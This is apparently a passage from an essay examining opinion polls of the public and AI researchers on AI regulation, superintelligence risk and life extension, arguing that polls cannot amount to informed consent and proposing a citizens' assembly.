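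University polls also find that people want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In August, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Support for more regulation doesn't seem to depend on who pays for the poll, though the level of support for a ban might.

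### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts from August to October 2024. The experts were Americans who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

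But the two groups had similar views on regulation. About six in ten of the public, and 56 per cent of the experts, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence that it would do so effectively. This is awkward for technoprogressives like Hughes, because people want democratic governments to control AI but don't expect them to do it well.

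In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. The median researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which is more than Aaronson would accept.

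Researchers who answer surveys may not be typical. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, says she ignored her invitation and suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to answer. That could distort the estimates of risk, but it isn't evidence that researchers actually agree about speed.

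### Do people want to live much longer?

Bostrom's case for taking a large risk depends on people wanting very long lives. In a 2013 Pew survey of 2,012 American adults, 38 per cent said they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120, while 56 per cent said they would not. Yet about two-thirds thought most other people would want them.

The Bryson Gillette poll found more enthusiasm. Fifty-eight per cent called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 per cent a bad one. But 83 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which would only match skilled humans. Some of the difference may come from distrust of the more powerful technology. The difference also fits the 2013 result, since people seem keener to cure diseases than to abolish death.

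In the same poll, 66 per cent said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. So at least 24 per cent must have accepted both the reason to build it and the reason not to, but the pollsters didn't ask them which was stronger.

### Would an answer to a pollster count as consent?

None of the questions above shows whether people accept Bostrom's trade, because none describes it. A pollster could ask whether they would launch superintelligence now with a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies, or wait nine years to lower that chance to 19 per cent, if success would probably give them centuries of healthy life. Few respondents are likely to have considered this choice, and most would need time to think.

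They would also need to know more about AI. Rutgers University reports that 59 per cent of Americans say they understand the basics of how it works, but that there is a gap between what people know and what they think they know. Better information might not make them more willing to go ahead. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 72 per cent of those who knew most about current AI wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. However, people who worked in AI were among the most likely to support unrestricted development.

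Even well-informed people may refuse for reasons that a calculation leaves out. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. A patient may want a person who can answer for the result, even if that preference would seem a mistake to someone who counted only correct diagnoses.

Polls are better evidence that people have not consented to superintelligence than that they have. If an AI company claimed that the public had accepted the danger, these results would be good evidence against it. But if two-thirds had answered the other way, that would not authorise a launch, just as telling a pollster that surgery sounds sensible doesn't count as consenting to an operation. Supporters of a ban should be equally careful, because the polls don't show what people would choose after careful thought.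 Häggström can accept this, since his rule forbids building superintelligence until people agree to it. But someone who thinks a ban also needs informed consent can't rely on the polls to supply it.

Governments could get a better answer from a citizens' assembly than from a poll. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 citizens chosen largely at random spent several weekends hearing experts and campaigners, then voted on what to recommend. A similar assembly could hear from Bostrom, Häggström and people with incurable diseases, and consider how much risk to accept at different levels of benefit. Its members would have to come from many countries, whereas every poll in the table covered only Americans.
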